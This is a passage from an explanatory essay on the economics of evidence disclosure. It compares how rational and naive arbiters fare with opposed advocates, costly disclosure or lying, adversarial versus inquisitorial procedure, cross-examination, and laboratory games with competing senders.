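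|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 12.5 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Always both or neither | 12.5 | 17.2 | 18.8 |

When the witnesses have separate sources, a rational arbiter does better with two who favour the plaintiff than with two who oppose each other. At least one of the plaintiff's witnesses has proof three times in four, so when both are silent, the arbiter is rightly suspicious and awards only 33. With opposed witnesses, only one wants to reveal any given figure, so there is only one chance of learning it. When the witnesses share a source, a second one on the same side adds nothing, and opposed witnesses are better.

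Bhattacharya and colleagues show that this pattern is general. Opposed experts are best only if their chances of being informed are correlated enough, and under fairly standard assumptions, like-minded experts are best when those chances are independent. They conclude that a decision maker should not usually seek experts with both opposed preferences and separate sources. But their decision maker is rational, and the last column shows that this advice can be wrong for a naive one. A naive decision maker doesn't lower her award when two plaintiff's witnesses say nothing, so she needs someone who will reveal the low figures.

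### When disclosure costs money

If both parties always have proof but presenting it costs 10, neither will present it to move the award by less than 10, so figures between 40 and 60 stay hidden. The naive arbiter misses by an average of 5 in these cases, but they are only a fifth of the total, so her average error across all cases is only 1. In general, a cost of *c* produces an average error of *c*²/100. At a cost of 25 the average error is 6.25, and at 50 nobody presents anything. If one party pays more than the other to present proof, as in the tile dispute, more of the hidden cases go against him.

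Without the defendant, the naive arbiter's average error would be 13. A rational arbiter facing the plaintiff alone would award 10 if the plaintiff stayed silent. The plaintiff would then prove every loss above 20, and the arbiter's average error would be 1. The defendant's presence makes the naive arbiter much more accurate but does not improve the rational arbiter's accuracy.

In *Strategic communication with reporting costs*, Emons and Fluet (2019) study two parties who weigh the cost of reporting against its effect on the decision. Some information never comes out, and the decision maker may gain by refusing in advance to hear one of the parties. She may also gain by committing to a rule that she will later regret. If the arbiter could commit to awarding nothing after silence, the plaintiff would prove every loss above 10, and the arbiter's average error would halve to 0.5. But once a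 plaintiff had stayed silent, the arbiter would be tempted to award something, because she would know that silent plaintiffs lost 5 on average.

### Why more advocates may disclose less

In the damages case, both parties know the same figure. Kartik and colleagues mainly study advocates who each hold a different piece of evidence, as when two witnesses saw different parts of an accident. The decision maker wants to know which of two possibilities is true, and each advocate wants to raise or lower the probability she assigns to one of them. If disclosure is free, each advocate discloses what he would alone, so adding another advocate can only help her. Each discloses less than he would alone if disclosure is costly, and more if concealment is costly.

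The explanation rests on a theorem from an earlier paper, *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019). When two people disagree about how likely something is, each expects new evidence, on average, to bring the other closer to his own view.

Suppose an arbiter is deciding whether a defendant is liable. The plaintiff has evidence that makes liability 50 percent likely, but if he stays silent, the arbiter will put it at 40 percent. Disclosing the evidence costs him the equivalent of 10 percentage points, so he is indifferent between disclosing it and staying silent. Now add a witness who has a 30 percent chance of revealing whether the defendant is liable and otherwise contributes nothing. If the plaintiff discloses, he and the arbiter agree on 50 percent, and he expects the witness to leave her estimate unchanged on average. If he stays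 silent, he still believes liability is 50 percent likely, so he expects her estimate to average 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 40, or 43 percent. Disclosure now gains him only 7 points, which is less than it costs, so he prefers to stay silent.

With a cost of concealment, the same mechanism makes the plaintiff more willing to disclose. Suppose silence leaves the arbiter at 60 percent, disclosure would leave her at 50, and hiding the evidence reduces the plaintiff's payoff by 10 points. He is again indifferent, but the witness lowers the arbiter's average estimate after his silence to 57 percent, so he prefers to disclose. In both cases, the effect depends only on how much information the witness brings. An opponent affects the plaintiff in the same way as an ally, so he isn't simply leaving the work to an ally.

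Kartik and colleagues give an example in which adding a second, opposed advocate makes the decision maker worse off. The initial probability of liability is 50 percent. Each party has evidence 80 percent of the time. That evidence is conclusive in 30 percent of cases and otherwise is a hint that is right 70 percent of the time. Disclosing it costs a party the equivalent of 36 percentage points in the decision maker's estimate of liability. Her loss is the squared difference between her estimate and the truth, and it would average 0.25 if she learned nothing.

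When the plaintiff is alone, his silence lowers the decision maker's estimate to 31 percent. Disclosing a favourable hint raises it to 70 percent, which is worth 34 to him after costs, so he discloses hints as well as conclusive proof. Once the defendant joins, silence from both parties leaves her estimate at 50 percent. A plaintiff with a hint then expects about 46 from staying silent, which is more than he would get by disclosing it. Both parties now disclose only conclusive proof, and the decision maker's average loss rises from 0.1864 to 0.19.

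The harm is small, and a slightly higher cost can remove it. At a cost of 38 points, there is an equilibrium in which the defendant stops disclosing anything, the plaintiff goes back to disclosing hints, and her loss returns to 0.1864.

All of this assumes that the decision maker interprets silence correctly. A naive decision maker stays at 50 percent when she hears nothing, and in the same example she gains from a second advocate. The plaintiff does not bother to show hints to her even when he is the only advocate, so her average loss with him alone is 0.22. Adding the defendant reduces her loss to 0.19 because she also sees his conclusive proof. A second advocate hurts a rational decision maker by making her less suspicious of silence, since that suspicion had forced the first advocate to speak. A naive decision maker is not suspicious of silence to begin with, so she avoids this harm.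 It is unknown whether she always gains from a second advocate, because the proof requires each advocate to expect her to interpret the other's silence correctly.

Hiding evidence is costly when the law punishes it. In 2015, for example, American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Kartik and colleagues find that additional advocates always help a rational decision maker when hiding evidence is costly.

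A naive arbiter can also benefit from hearing opposing parties. Suppose a court fines parties 10 for hiding proof. A plaintiff who appears alone will prove every loss above 40. If he faces a defendant who has proof half the time, hiding a low figure works only half the time but still costs him 10, so he will prove every loss above 30.

Kartik and colleagues' results also depend on advocates caring about the decision maker's average estimate. If advocates have other attitudes to risk, the effects of both kinds of cost can reverse.

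### When advocates can lie

The parties may have no documents and simply state figures. If lying took no effort and carried no risk, two parties with directly opposed interests could convey no information to the arbiter. But lying often takes effort or risks exposure, and bigger lies tend to be harder or riskier. Vaccari's *Competition in Costly Talk* studies two senders who know the truth and can misreport it under these conditions, while the receiver chooses between two actions.

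His introductory example translates easily to the damages case. The arbiter must decide whether a claim may proceed, which requires damages of at least 50. Winning is worth 40 to either party, and each point by which a party misstates the damages lowers its payoff by 1. The arbiter averages the two parties' figures and lets the claim proceed if the average is at least 50.

If the true damages are 70 or more, both parties tell the truth. To get the claim dismissed, the defendant would have to name a figure below 30, and a lie of that size would cost him more than the 40 he would gain. By the same reasoning, both tell the truth when the damages are 30 or less.

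If the damages are 60 and the plaintiff tells the truth, the defendant can win by naming a figure below 40. The plaintiff can prevent this by exaggerating, but a defendant who expects enough exaggeration does better to tell the truth. The plaintiff then has no need to exaggerate, and the defendant is tempted to lie again. In the only stable outcome, both are unpredictable, and each tells the truth half the time. The rest of the time, the plaintiff names a figure between 60 and 80 and the defendant names one between 20 and 40, with every figure in the range equally likely. The arbiter wrongly dismisses the claim 37.5 percent of the time. Across all claims from 0 to 100, she makes the wrong decision about 13 percent of the time.

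In some other equilibria the arbiter never errs, but Vaccari shows that they rest on strange beliefs. In one, the plaintiff claims 90 whenever his damages are between 50 and 90, and the defendant tells the truth. To keep the plaintiff claiming 90, the arbiter must dismiss the case if both parties say 60, even though the defendant would be speaking against his own interest. If she believed them, a plaintiff with damages of 60 would tell the truth to avoid the cost of exaggerating, and this would no longer be an equilibrium.

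Sanesi and Vaccari ask whether the receiver does better with two such senders or with one. A sufficiently sceptical receiver may prefer one sender. If the arbiter hears only the plaintiff and demands that he claim at least 90, no plaintiff with damages below 50 finds it worthwhile to lie, and she makes no mistakes. But this requires her to find a claim of 89 far less convincing than a claim of 90, just because 90 is the figure many plaintiffs name. Sanesi and Vaccari propose a rule for selecting equilibria that excludes such jumps in belief. Under that rule, plaintiffs with damages between 30 and 70 all claim 70, and she lets them all proceed.

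The table shows how often the arbiter decides wrongly. The naive arbiter believes the plaintiff if only the plaintiff speaks, and averages the two parties' figures if both speak.

| | Plaintiff alone | Both parties, lies equally costly | Both parties, defendant cannot lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational arbiter, using Sanesi and Vaccari's selection rule | 20% | 13% | 0% |
| Naive arbiter | 40% | 13% | 20% |

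For the rational arbiter, the numbers match Sanesi and Vaccari's main findings. A second, opposed source helps when the two are evenly matched or when its own lies are costly enough. As lying becomes more costly for the second source, it stops distorting, but it still limits how much the first source can distort.

The naive arbiter does equally well when the parties are evenly matched, because averaging their claims is then the right rule. She does worse when the defendant cannot lie, because she doesn't know to give his claim more weight. If the damages are 40, for example, he reports 40, the plaintiff claims 60, and she lets the case proceed because the average is 50. She still makes half as many errors as when she hears only the plaintiff, but making the defendant more honest than the plaintiff raises her error rate from 13 to 20 percent. Penalties for lying therefore help her most if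 they bind both sides.

Kartik and colleagues (2019) show that a sender has less reason to falsify evidence when the receiver has better outside information, because he expects that information to undo part of any false impression. They assume a rational receiver, but the same reasoning should also apply to one who believes the lie at first, as long as she understands the outside evidence.

Better decisions for the receiver do not always raise total welfare. Sanesi and Vaccari give an example in which a single source's lies change the decision only when the receiver has little to lose. In a typical case, in hundredths of their payoff units, the receiver loses 5 from the wrong decision and a silent opponent loses 15, while the source gains 75 and spends 39 on the lie. The net gain is 16. The source also spends on exaggerations that don't change the decision. Counting these, total welfare is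 only about 0.2 percent higher than it would be with a second source whose lying costs were very high. The argument applies when the decision creates or destroys something of value. An award of damages only moves money from one party to the other, so a lie that changes the award reduces total welfare by whatever was spent on it.

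## Adversarial and inquisitorial fact-finding in court

Legal systems differ on whether an arbiter who distrusts what two opposed parties tell her should investigate for herself. In an adversarial procedure, the parties gather and present the evidence, while in an inquisitorial procedure a neutral official, often the judge, gathers it. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) uses fuller definitions from the legal scholar Jolowicz. Under the adversarial procedure, the parties decide what the dispute is about and what material the court will see. The judge may not call a witness or demand a document, and may question witnesses only to clarify what they meant. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the judge examines the witnesses, decides whether to summon the parties for questioning, and finds an expert if one is needed.

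Courts in England and the United States lean towards the adversarial procedure, and those in continental Europe, Japan and Latin America towards the inquisitorial one, but real systems mix the two. Emons and Fluet note that in civil disputes the parties supply most of the evidence even in countries with so-called inquisitorial courts, where the main difference is that the judge has more control over how they present it. In *Cross-Examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2021) describe hybrid systems in which the parties question a witness before the judge does, and others in which the judge questions first.

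Economists also use "inquisitorial" in two senses. Some mean a neutral investigator who searches for evidence, while others mean a judge who decides which parties must testify.

### What to make of an unproved claim

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, makes a strong theoretical case for letting the parties present the evidence. In Shin's model, the adversarial procedure gives better decisions even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. Its advantage comes from the burden of proof, which determines who loses when nobody proves anything. If one party probably has evidence but shows none, the arbitrator can hold that against them. An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds nothing cannot draw this inference, because no party has chosen to stay silent.

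The damages dispute illustrates this when each party only sometimes has proof of the figure. An arbiter who investigates for herself finds the figure as often as the average party would have proof of it, and awards 50 when she doesn't find it. The table gives the average error in the award.

| Plaintiff has proof | Defendant has proof | Arbiter investigates | Parties present evidence, rational arbiter | Parties present evidence, naive arbiter |
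|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 70% | 50% | 10 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 90% | 50% | 7.5 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 50% | 6.25 | 0 | 6.25 |

Each improvement in the plaintiff's records helps the rational arbiter more than the one before, because the plaintiff's silence becomes more suspicious. Shin (1996), in an earlier working paper with the same title, identifies these increasing returns, which an arbiter's own investigation lacks, as the source of the adversarial advantage. In this example the advantage disappears when both parties are equally likely to have proof, because silence from both then favors neither side.

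The naive arbiter doesn't get this benefit. She awards 50 whenever she hears nothing, so her accuracy depends only on how often somebody proves the figure. Her errors under the adversarial procedure therefore match those of an equally well-informed arbiter who investigates here.

A naive judge could follow a legal rule instead of reasoning for herself. Suppose the law requires her to award nothing unless the plaintiff proves his loss. If the plaintiff has proof 90 percent of the time and the defendant has it 50 percent of the time, this rule cuts her average error from 7.5 to 5, close to what a rational arbiter achieves. But if the defendant has the better records, the same rule raises her average error to 25. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to know which side usually has the evidence.

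Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested Shin's theory on cases where the decisive facts did not come out at the hearing. Their decision makers did not draw the inferences from silence that Shin assumes. Those in the adversarial procedure were also more inclined to divide the money equally than those in the inquisitorial one, much as the naive arbiter awards 50. People may also choose an equal split out of caution or fairness, so it does not prove naivety. In the version published in 2004, Block and Parker report that the inquisitorial decision makers were more accurate in these cases, the reverse of Shin's prediction.

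### Giving someone a reason to look

Shin's argument concerns how to use information that people already have. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask who will take the trouble to gather information, and argue that partisans are more likely to do so than an equally able neutral official.

Suppose the standard award for an injury is 50, and the court will raise or lower it if someone finds a good reason. An investigator can look for a reason to raise it or a reason to lower it. Each search takes time and effort worth 10 and succeeds 40 percent of the time. If both reasons turn up, they cancel out and the award stays at 50. The court cannot see how hard anyone looked, so it can base pay only on the outcome.

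Suppose the court hires one neutral official and pays him a bonus whenever the award changes. If he searches for reasons on one side only, he earns the bonus 40 percent of the time. If he searches on both sides, he earns it when he finds exactly one reason, which happens 48 percent of the time. The second search raises his chances by 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 125 to make that search worth his effort. With a bonus of 125, the court pays him 60 on average for work that costs him 20.

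This assumes that he commits to both searches in advance. If he can stop after finding something, no bonus will make him continue, because another discovery could only cancel the first and lose him his pay. He will then change the award 64 percent of the time, although a full search would justify a change only 48 percent of the time. A judge who takes his file at face value will not notice that it is one-sided.

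Now suppose the court hires two advocates and pays each a bonus only if the award moves in his direction. An advocate who searches wins when he finds his reason and his opponent does not, which happens 24 percent of the time. A bonus of about 42 is enough to cover the cost of his search, and the court spends 20 in total on average, the same as the cost of the two searches. In a real lawsuit the court doesn't need to pay a bonus, since each party already wants to win.

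This argument works better with a naive arbiter than Shin's does. The advocates search because evidence changes her decision, and she only has to respond to what they show her. If neither finds anything, she can leave the award at 50, because both were equally likely to find evidence.

Block and Parker consider their decision makers' preference for equal division consistent with Dewatripont and Tirole's theory, which implies that advocates produce more moderate outcomes and a single investigator more extreme ones. But the theory attributes moderation to evidence that cancels out, whereas Block and Parker's decision makers showed this preference in cases where the decisive evidence never emerged.

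Experiments on lawyers' behaviour bear more directly on effort. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had participants, only some of whom worked for one of the parties, gather facts about a case and pass them on to a decision maker. The researchers controlled how far the facts they found favoured one side. Partisan investigators searched especially hard when the early facts went against their client. This supports the idea that partisanship motivates people, but it also means a weak case can look stronger than it is. In the tile dispute, the supplier had the weaker case, and if it had tested 50% more tiles, the award would have fallen from the correct 70 to 61.

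The same researchers had already examined whether partisan presentation helps a decision maker who starts out biased. In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and Lind had either two people present opposing sides of a case or one person present both. Prior bias affected the verdict less when two people presented. This agrees with Froeb and Kobayashi's theory that evidence from both sides can overcome a jury's prior belief. However, one person reading out both sides does not represent an inquisitorial judge well, because a judge can ask for more evidence when in doubt.

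### Paying for two searches

The economist Gordon Tullock argued that adversarial procedure is wasteful. As Emons and Fluet summarise his criticism, the parties duplicate each other's work and spend too much on producing misleading information.

In the tile dispute, for example, the builder and the supplier paid for 42 tests and hid half the results, so the jury learned no more than it would have from 21 tiles picked at random. An official could have tested 21 tiles and shown the jury every result for half the price. But he would need a reason to do the work, and he would have to do it as cheaply as the parties. If they know where the relevant tiles are and he has to search for them, his tests might cost 2 each instead of 1, and there would be no saving.

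A court can also combine the parties' evidence with its own. Parisi (2000), in *Rent-Seeking through Litigation*, treats the choice between adversarial and inquisitorial systems as a sliding scale. Suppose the judge commissions a sound estimate of the share of faulty tiles and gives it half the weight in the award. The parties now compete over 50 instead of 100, so they spend 21 between them instead of 42. The award still averages 70, and total spending falls if the court's estimate costs less than 21.

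In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains find that the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost than the inquisitorial procedure. They still think the inquisitorial procedure may be better, because the state can control all spending on investigation. Under the adversarial procedure, spending depends mainly on what individuals can afford, which may lead to too little justice and large inequalities.

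Kobayashi and Froeb weighed the parties' superior information in an adversarial system against the official's neutrality in an inquisitorial one, and found that neither system always does better. But even with equal information, the systems can differ in accuracy because they use different parts of the evidence. Suppose true damages are 50, and the plaintiff and the defendant each consult ten experts. The plaintiff presents his highest estimate, the defendant presents his lowest, and the court takes the midpoint. A neutral official would instead consult twenty experts and average all their estimates.

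| How experts' estimates vary | Typical error, midpoint of the two extremes | Typical error, average of all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 100 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| In a bell curve around 50, with the same overall spread | 12.0 | 6.5 |

(The typical error is the standard deviation of the court's figure.) When estimates cannot go beyond fixed limits, the extremes stay close to those limits and their midpoint is a good guide. When estimates follow a bell curve, the extremes vary a lot from case to case, so relying on them ignores evidence that is more reliable. To choose the better method, the court needs to know how experts' opinions vary, and a naive arbiter is unlikely to know this.

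### Ordering testimony or waiting for it

In Emons and Fluet's comparison, the parties know the facts under either procedure, and the judge does not investigate even in the inquisitorial one. The inquisitorial judge decides in advance whether to hear both parties, one of them, or neither, whereas an adversarial judge waits to see who testifies.

They first consider testimony that is truthful but expensive to give. In the damages case, if testifying costs a party 10, parties who decide for themselves whether to testify do not report figures between 40 and 60.

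| Procedure | Average cost of testimony | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Parties decide whether to testify | 8 | 1 |
| Judge orders one party to testify | 10 | 0 |
| Judge hears nobody | 0 | 25 |

If each unit of error does society between a third of a unit and 2 units of monetary harm, the parties should decide whether to testify. They can save the cost of a hearing when the default award is nearly right, while a judge who must choose in advance cannot. If errors do more harm than that, the judge should order testimony every time, and if they do less, she should hear nobody. Emons and Fluet measure errors by their squares and use a bell curve of possible damages, but find the same pattern. Since the parties are equally placed, the average is the correct award when neither testifies, and a naive arbiter does as well as a rational one.

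The choice is harder when parties can inflate their testimony. Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, assume that a party can misstate the damages, but that the cost rises ever faster with the size of the lie, perhaps because experts charge more to support it. Suppose the cost is the square of the misstatement divided by 40, so that misstating the damages by 10 costs 2.5 and misstating them by 20 costs 10.

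If the arbiter hears only the plaintiff, each extra unit he claims brings him one more unit of damages, so he exaggerates until the next unit would cost him more than that, which happens at 20. If she hears both parties and averages their figures, each extra unit of exaggeration changes the damages by only half a unit, so the plaintiff overstates by 10 and the defendant understates by 10. Together they spend 5 on exaggeration, compared with 10 for the plaintiff alone. If appearing in court costs each party less than 5, hearing both is cheaper than hearing one.

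A rational arbiter sets the right award whether she hears one party or both. When she hears only the plaintiff, she knows he has added 20 and subtracts it. He still exaggerates because she would subtract 20 from an honest figure too. Emons and Fluet remark that he exaggerates exactly as much as he would before an arbiter who believed him. A naive arbiter would award him 20 too much. If she hears both parties, she only needs to average their claims, because their exaggerations cancel out.

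Under the adversarial procedure in the 2011 model, though, the parties are free to stay away, and they never both testify. If the truth is close to what the arbiter expects, neither appears. Otherwise, only the party favoured by the truth does. An inquisitorial judge can require both to appear, which provides the two-sided hearing people associate with adversarial courts and reduces exaggeration. When lying costs the parties a lot and appearing costs them little, Emons and Fluet find that the inquisitorial procedure is better, however much weight society gives to accuracy.

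Having the parties testify one after the other can also help. Emons and Fluet show that both may then tell the truth, because the first to speak knows that exaggerating would provoke the second to exaggerate too.

### Rival explanations and neutral experts

Many disputes depend on what the evidence means. In trials over company mergers, for example, economists hired by opposing sides build models to predict how prices will change, and a tribunal that could not have built either model has to choose between them. Froeb and colleagues say that appointing a neutral expert is probably the most common proposal for reforming American courts.

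They assume that such an expert finds the most likely explanation, and compare the expert with two litigants who each propose their own. The expert adds nothing if the court can always tell which explanation is more likely. In their example, the court sometimes gets this wrong. Two pieces of evidence point to 20 and 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the best explanation implies damages of 35. The plaintiff proposes an explanation that implies 51, the defendant proposes one that implies 25, and the court sides with the plaintiff 43 percent of the time.

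The average award is 36, so the court is only slightly biased. But whichever model it chooses, its award differs from the correct 35 by 10 or 16. An expert who found the best explanation would avoid these swings. So would a court that averaged the two proposals, with more weight on the more credible one, since it would award 36 every time.

The evidence favours the plaintiff less, and he also claims that it is less informative than the defendant does. His model allows for more random variation, so evidence far from his figure seems less damaging to his case. Froeb and colleagues compare this to a familiar tactic in litigation and political campaigns. A decision maker who cannot judge how noisy the evidence is would struggle to recognise the tactic, and hearing a second model would not necessarily teach her to judge the noise.

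### Questioning the other side's witness

In cross-examination, a party or his lawyer questions a witness the other side has called. John Henry Wigmore, a leading American scholar of evidence, called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth." He also warned that a lawyer can use it to make the truth look false. Fluet and Lanzi examine both possibilities in a model where questioning may suggest that a witness has withheld evidence.

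In their example, a patient sues a doctor over a complication. Careless treatment always causes it, while careful treatment causes it only in the 2.5 percent of patients with a certain precondition. Doctors are careless 5 percent of the time, so when the complication occurs, there is a 68 percent chance that the doctor was careless, and the patient should win unless further evidence emerges. Half of all patients have old medical records that show whether they have the precondition. Patients hide a record that would hurt their case, but if a record exists, the doctor finds it 70 percent of the time. The court decides 20.9 percent of these cases wrongly.

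The doctor can now cross-examine any patient who shows no record. Patients who are hiding one always stumble, but so do some who have nothing to hide. The doctor can choose between mild questioning, which makes 26 percent of honest patients stumble, and harsh questioning, which makes 92 percent stumble. The court knows these rates.

If the doctor keeps searching for records, only the mild questions help him. When a patient struggles to answer them, the court is exactly undecided about carelessness, so the doctor wins. The patient's overall chance of winning falls from 88 to 70 percent, but the error rate stays at 20.9 percent because the court catches some patients who hid their records and wrongly rejects an equal number of good claims.

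The doctor then realises that he no longer needs to search, because everyone who hides a record stumbles under questioning. The court understands this too, so it no longer counts his failure to produce a record in the patient's favour. It starts out more suspicious of the patient, and even a stumble over the harsh questions is now enough to decide the case for the doctor, so he switches to those questions. The patient's chance of winning drops to 37 percent, and the error rate rises to 33.4 percent.

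Fluet and Lanzi find that this problem is general. If the amount of evidence stayed the same, partisan questioning would not change a rational court's accuracy. But the party who can cross-examine looks for less evidence, and the party who expects to be questioned may do the same.

They then allow re-examination, in which the witness's own lawyer asks further questions so the witness can explain an answer that looked bad. The cross-examiner can no longer gain from questions that trip up too many honest witnesses, since his opponent would undo the damage. If both lawyers are equally skilled, their questioning becomes as informative as questioning by an equally skilled neutral judge.

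Re-examination does not guarantee that a court does better than it would with no questioning. Fluet and Lanzi give an example with two sets of possible questions that are about equally good overall at telling honest witnesses from deceitful ones, though one set is better at catching deceitful witnesses without tripping up honest ones. A court that saw all the evidence would be right 80 percent of the time.

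| Correct decisions | Questions that can spare honest witnesses | Questions that are worse at sparing them |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination only | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| Cross-examination and re-examination | 74.0% | 73.3% |

With the better set of questions, re-examination cuts the share of honest witnesses who fail from 24 to 3 percent and the share of deceitful witnesses who fail from 75 to 49 percent. The differences in final accuracy are small. Questioning usually reduces what the parties spend on evidence, so society might accept a slight loss of accuracy.

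All these figures assume that the court knows how often an honest witness would fail. That knowledge limits how harsh the cross-examiner's questions can usefully be, because a test that everybody fails would prove nothing. If a naive jury took any stumble as a sign of deceit, the cross-examiner could choose the harshest questions from the start. Re-examination should therefore matter more with such a jury, provided the jury can follow the explanation.

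### Who knows about the hidden fact

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and their colleagues Vyborna and Dusek compared the two procedures in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000). A participant called the referee had to decide a dispute between two others. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled all the fact-finding and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the fact-finding, and the parties served only as witnesses with an interest in the result.

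One party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and held information that discredited him. When only he knew about it, the inquisitorial procedure uncovered more of the hidden facts and led to more accurate decisions. When his opponent, "Mr. Right", had some clue about what he was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better in both respects.

Mr. Right had the same motive to expose the truth whether or not he had a clue, so opposition alone cannot explain the difference between the two conditions. Milgrom and Roberts's argument requires that the party who would gain from a correction also knows what needs correcting. Without a clue, Mr. Right did not know where to look, and the passive referee could not look for him.

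In the damages dispute, suppose the plaintiff is hiding a low repair bill. If the defendant does not know that any repair took place, a judge who can question the plaintiff and demand his papers is more likely to find the bill than a judge who relies on the parties for evidence. But if the defendant saw a roofer's van outside the house, he knows to ask about repairs, and even a judge who relies on the parties will hear about the bill.

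## Laboratory tests with competing senders

In Block and colleagues' court experiments, the adversarial procedure did better only when Mr. Right had some clue about what his opponent was hiding. Other experimenters have used simpler games, in which they can add a second sender and change little else. A second sender may bring out more evidence, and he may also change how the receiver treats what stays hidden. She might grow more suspicious of a silent sender when another one speaks, or she might become less wary because she trusts competition to protect her.

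Most of these experiments do not test Milgrom and Roberts's theorem. The receiver is a shopper choosing between sellers, and each seller can describe only his own product. Each seller wants her business but cannot prove what his rival is hiding. In the damages case, the rival seller would be a second plaintiff with a separate claim, not the defendant.

### Two sellers with a number each

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, added a second sender to the game of Jin, Luca and Martin, in which a sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or stays silent. The 173 subjects played 30 rounds without feedback. Some receivers faced one sender. Others faced two, whose numbers were drawn independently. These receivers guessed both numbers and said which sender they preferred. The computer then chose the preferred sender three times in four and the other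 sender otherwise. The chosen sender earned more when the receiver's guess of his number was higher, and the other sender earned nothing. The receiver was paid for how accurately she had guessed the chosen sender's number.

| | One sender | Two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who revealed a 1 | 7% | 9% |
| Senders who revealed a 2 | 25% | 41% |
| Senders who revealed a 3 | 71% | 85% |
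| Senders who revealed a 4 | 91% | 98% |
| Senders who revealed a 5 | 97% | 98% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.29 | 2.23 |
| True average after silence | 1.85 | 1.62 |

Competition increased disclosure because receivers favoured senders who revealed their numbers. When only one of the two senders did so, receivers preferred him about 97 percent of the time. This preference requires no scepticism, since a receiver who can see the number can report it and earn the maximum.

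The payoffs explain why competition mattered most for middling numbers. A single sender with a 2 earned 17 points if he revealed it and roughly 28 if he hid it, given what receivers guessed after silence, so hiding it gained him about 11 points. If he had a rival who stayed silent, revealing the 2 gave him a 75 percent chance of 17 points, or about 13 on average, while hiding it gave him a 50 percent chance of 28, or 14 on average. Competition therefore cut the gain from hiding a 2 to about 1 point, but hiding it was still slightly better.

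Receivers did not become less naive. Their guesses after silence barely changed, and the difference was not statistically significant. The numbers senders withheld were now lower, so receivers overestimated them by 0.62 instead of 0.44. Receivers guessed about the same whether or not the other sender had revealed a number, although Sheth had expected a blank next to a revealed number to look suspicious. They also underestimated how often senders revealed middling and high numbers.

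Receivers still earned significantly more with two senders, partly because they could favour a sender who had revealed his number. When Sheth removed this advantage by averaging the receiver's results over both senders, the gain was only marginally significant (p = 0.054). The published version, *Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2021), reaches the same conclusions.

Despite the extra disclosure, receivers' guesses still erred in the senders' favour. They were about 0.2 too high on average in both treatments, counting guesses about revealed numbers and weighting all five numbers equally. With one sender, receivers had guessed too low about hidden 3s and 4s and too high about hidden 1s, and these errors partly offset each other in the average. With competition, senders revealed most of the 3s and 4s that had been hidden, which made guesses about them more accurate, but the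 1s stayed hidden.

Evidence from real markets is less consistent. Sheth contrasts the result with a 2005 study by Ginger Jin, who found that American health insurers in relatively competitive areas became less likely over time to disclose their quality through a national accreditation body. Sheth suggests that insurers could build a local reputation or compete on price instead of disclosing quality, options the laboratory senders did not have. However, Burks and colleagues found that more competition led banks to disclose more, especially bad news.

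### Buyers who feel protected

A revealed number in Sheth's game needs no interpretation, but Sihong Zhang and Stefan Penczynski studied evidence that buyers have to discount even after they see it. *Strategic Behavior in Markets and Teams* (Zhang, 2018) describes an early version of their experiment, with 160 students. Each seller knew the value of his product, which was between 200 and 1,000 points, and had ten pieces of evidence about it. Each piece equalled the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 100. The seller could choose which pieces to show but could not alter them.

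The buyer saw the selection and made a bid. The computer drew a price within 200 points of the true value, and she bought the product at that price if her bid was at least as high. Her best strategy was therefore to bid what she thought the product was worth. If the sale went through, the seller received her bid less his costs, so he wanted her to bid high. In some games each buyer faced a single seller, and in others she chose one of four.

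| | One seller | Four competing sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of evidence shown, out of ten | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| How far the average of the evidence exceeded the true value (with four sellers, for the one the buyer chose) | 75 | 39 |
| How far buyers bid below that average | 67 | 14 |
| How far they bid above the true value | 6 | 25 |
| Buyers' average earnings | 40.5 | 42.7 |

(The figures for one seller do not quite add up because sellers showed nothing in six cases.)

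Competing sellers showed more evidence, and it was less misleading. Buyers were therefore right to reduce their discount somewhat, but they reduced it far too much. When sellers showed exactly four pieces, buyers facing a single seller bid 60 below the average of the four, when the right discount was about 73. Buyers who had chosen among four sellers bid only 16 below the average, although the evidence was equally selective and the right discount was still about 74.

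Buyers favored sellers who showed more evidence. On average, the seller they chose showed 1.4 more pieces than his rivals. But buyers also preferred sellers whose evidence pointed to a high value. This didn't benefit buyers, because the price rose with the product's value. The preference also rewarded sellers for selecting flattering evidence.

Zhang concludes that buyers' lower scepticism nearly cancelled the benefit of competition, but buyers' earnings are an insensitive measure of this. A buyer who always bid the exact value would earn 50 points on average, and one who always bid 25 too much would still earn more than 49. Most of their losses must have come from individual bids that were much too high or too low. The size of the discount is better evidence that buyers became less sceptical.

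Experience reduced the problem but did not remove it. Participants switched between buying and selling halfway through each game. Buyers who had a choice of four sellers overbid by 36 on average in the first half and by 15 in the second. With a single seller, buyers went from overbidding by 17 to underbidding by 6.

Zhang and Penczynski looked for the cause in further sessions with 93 participants, all buyers, who saw evidence recorded in the earlier games. In one version, no seller gained or lost from the bids, so buyers had no reason to reward a seller for being open. In another, buyers could not choose the seller, which ruled out overconfidence in their choice. In the third, the four sellers had originally faced no competition. Buyers discounted by less than 2 points on average in all three versions. In the third, they overbid by 56 points, because the sellers had been as selective as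 any monopolist.

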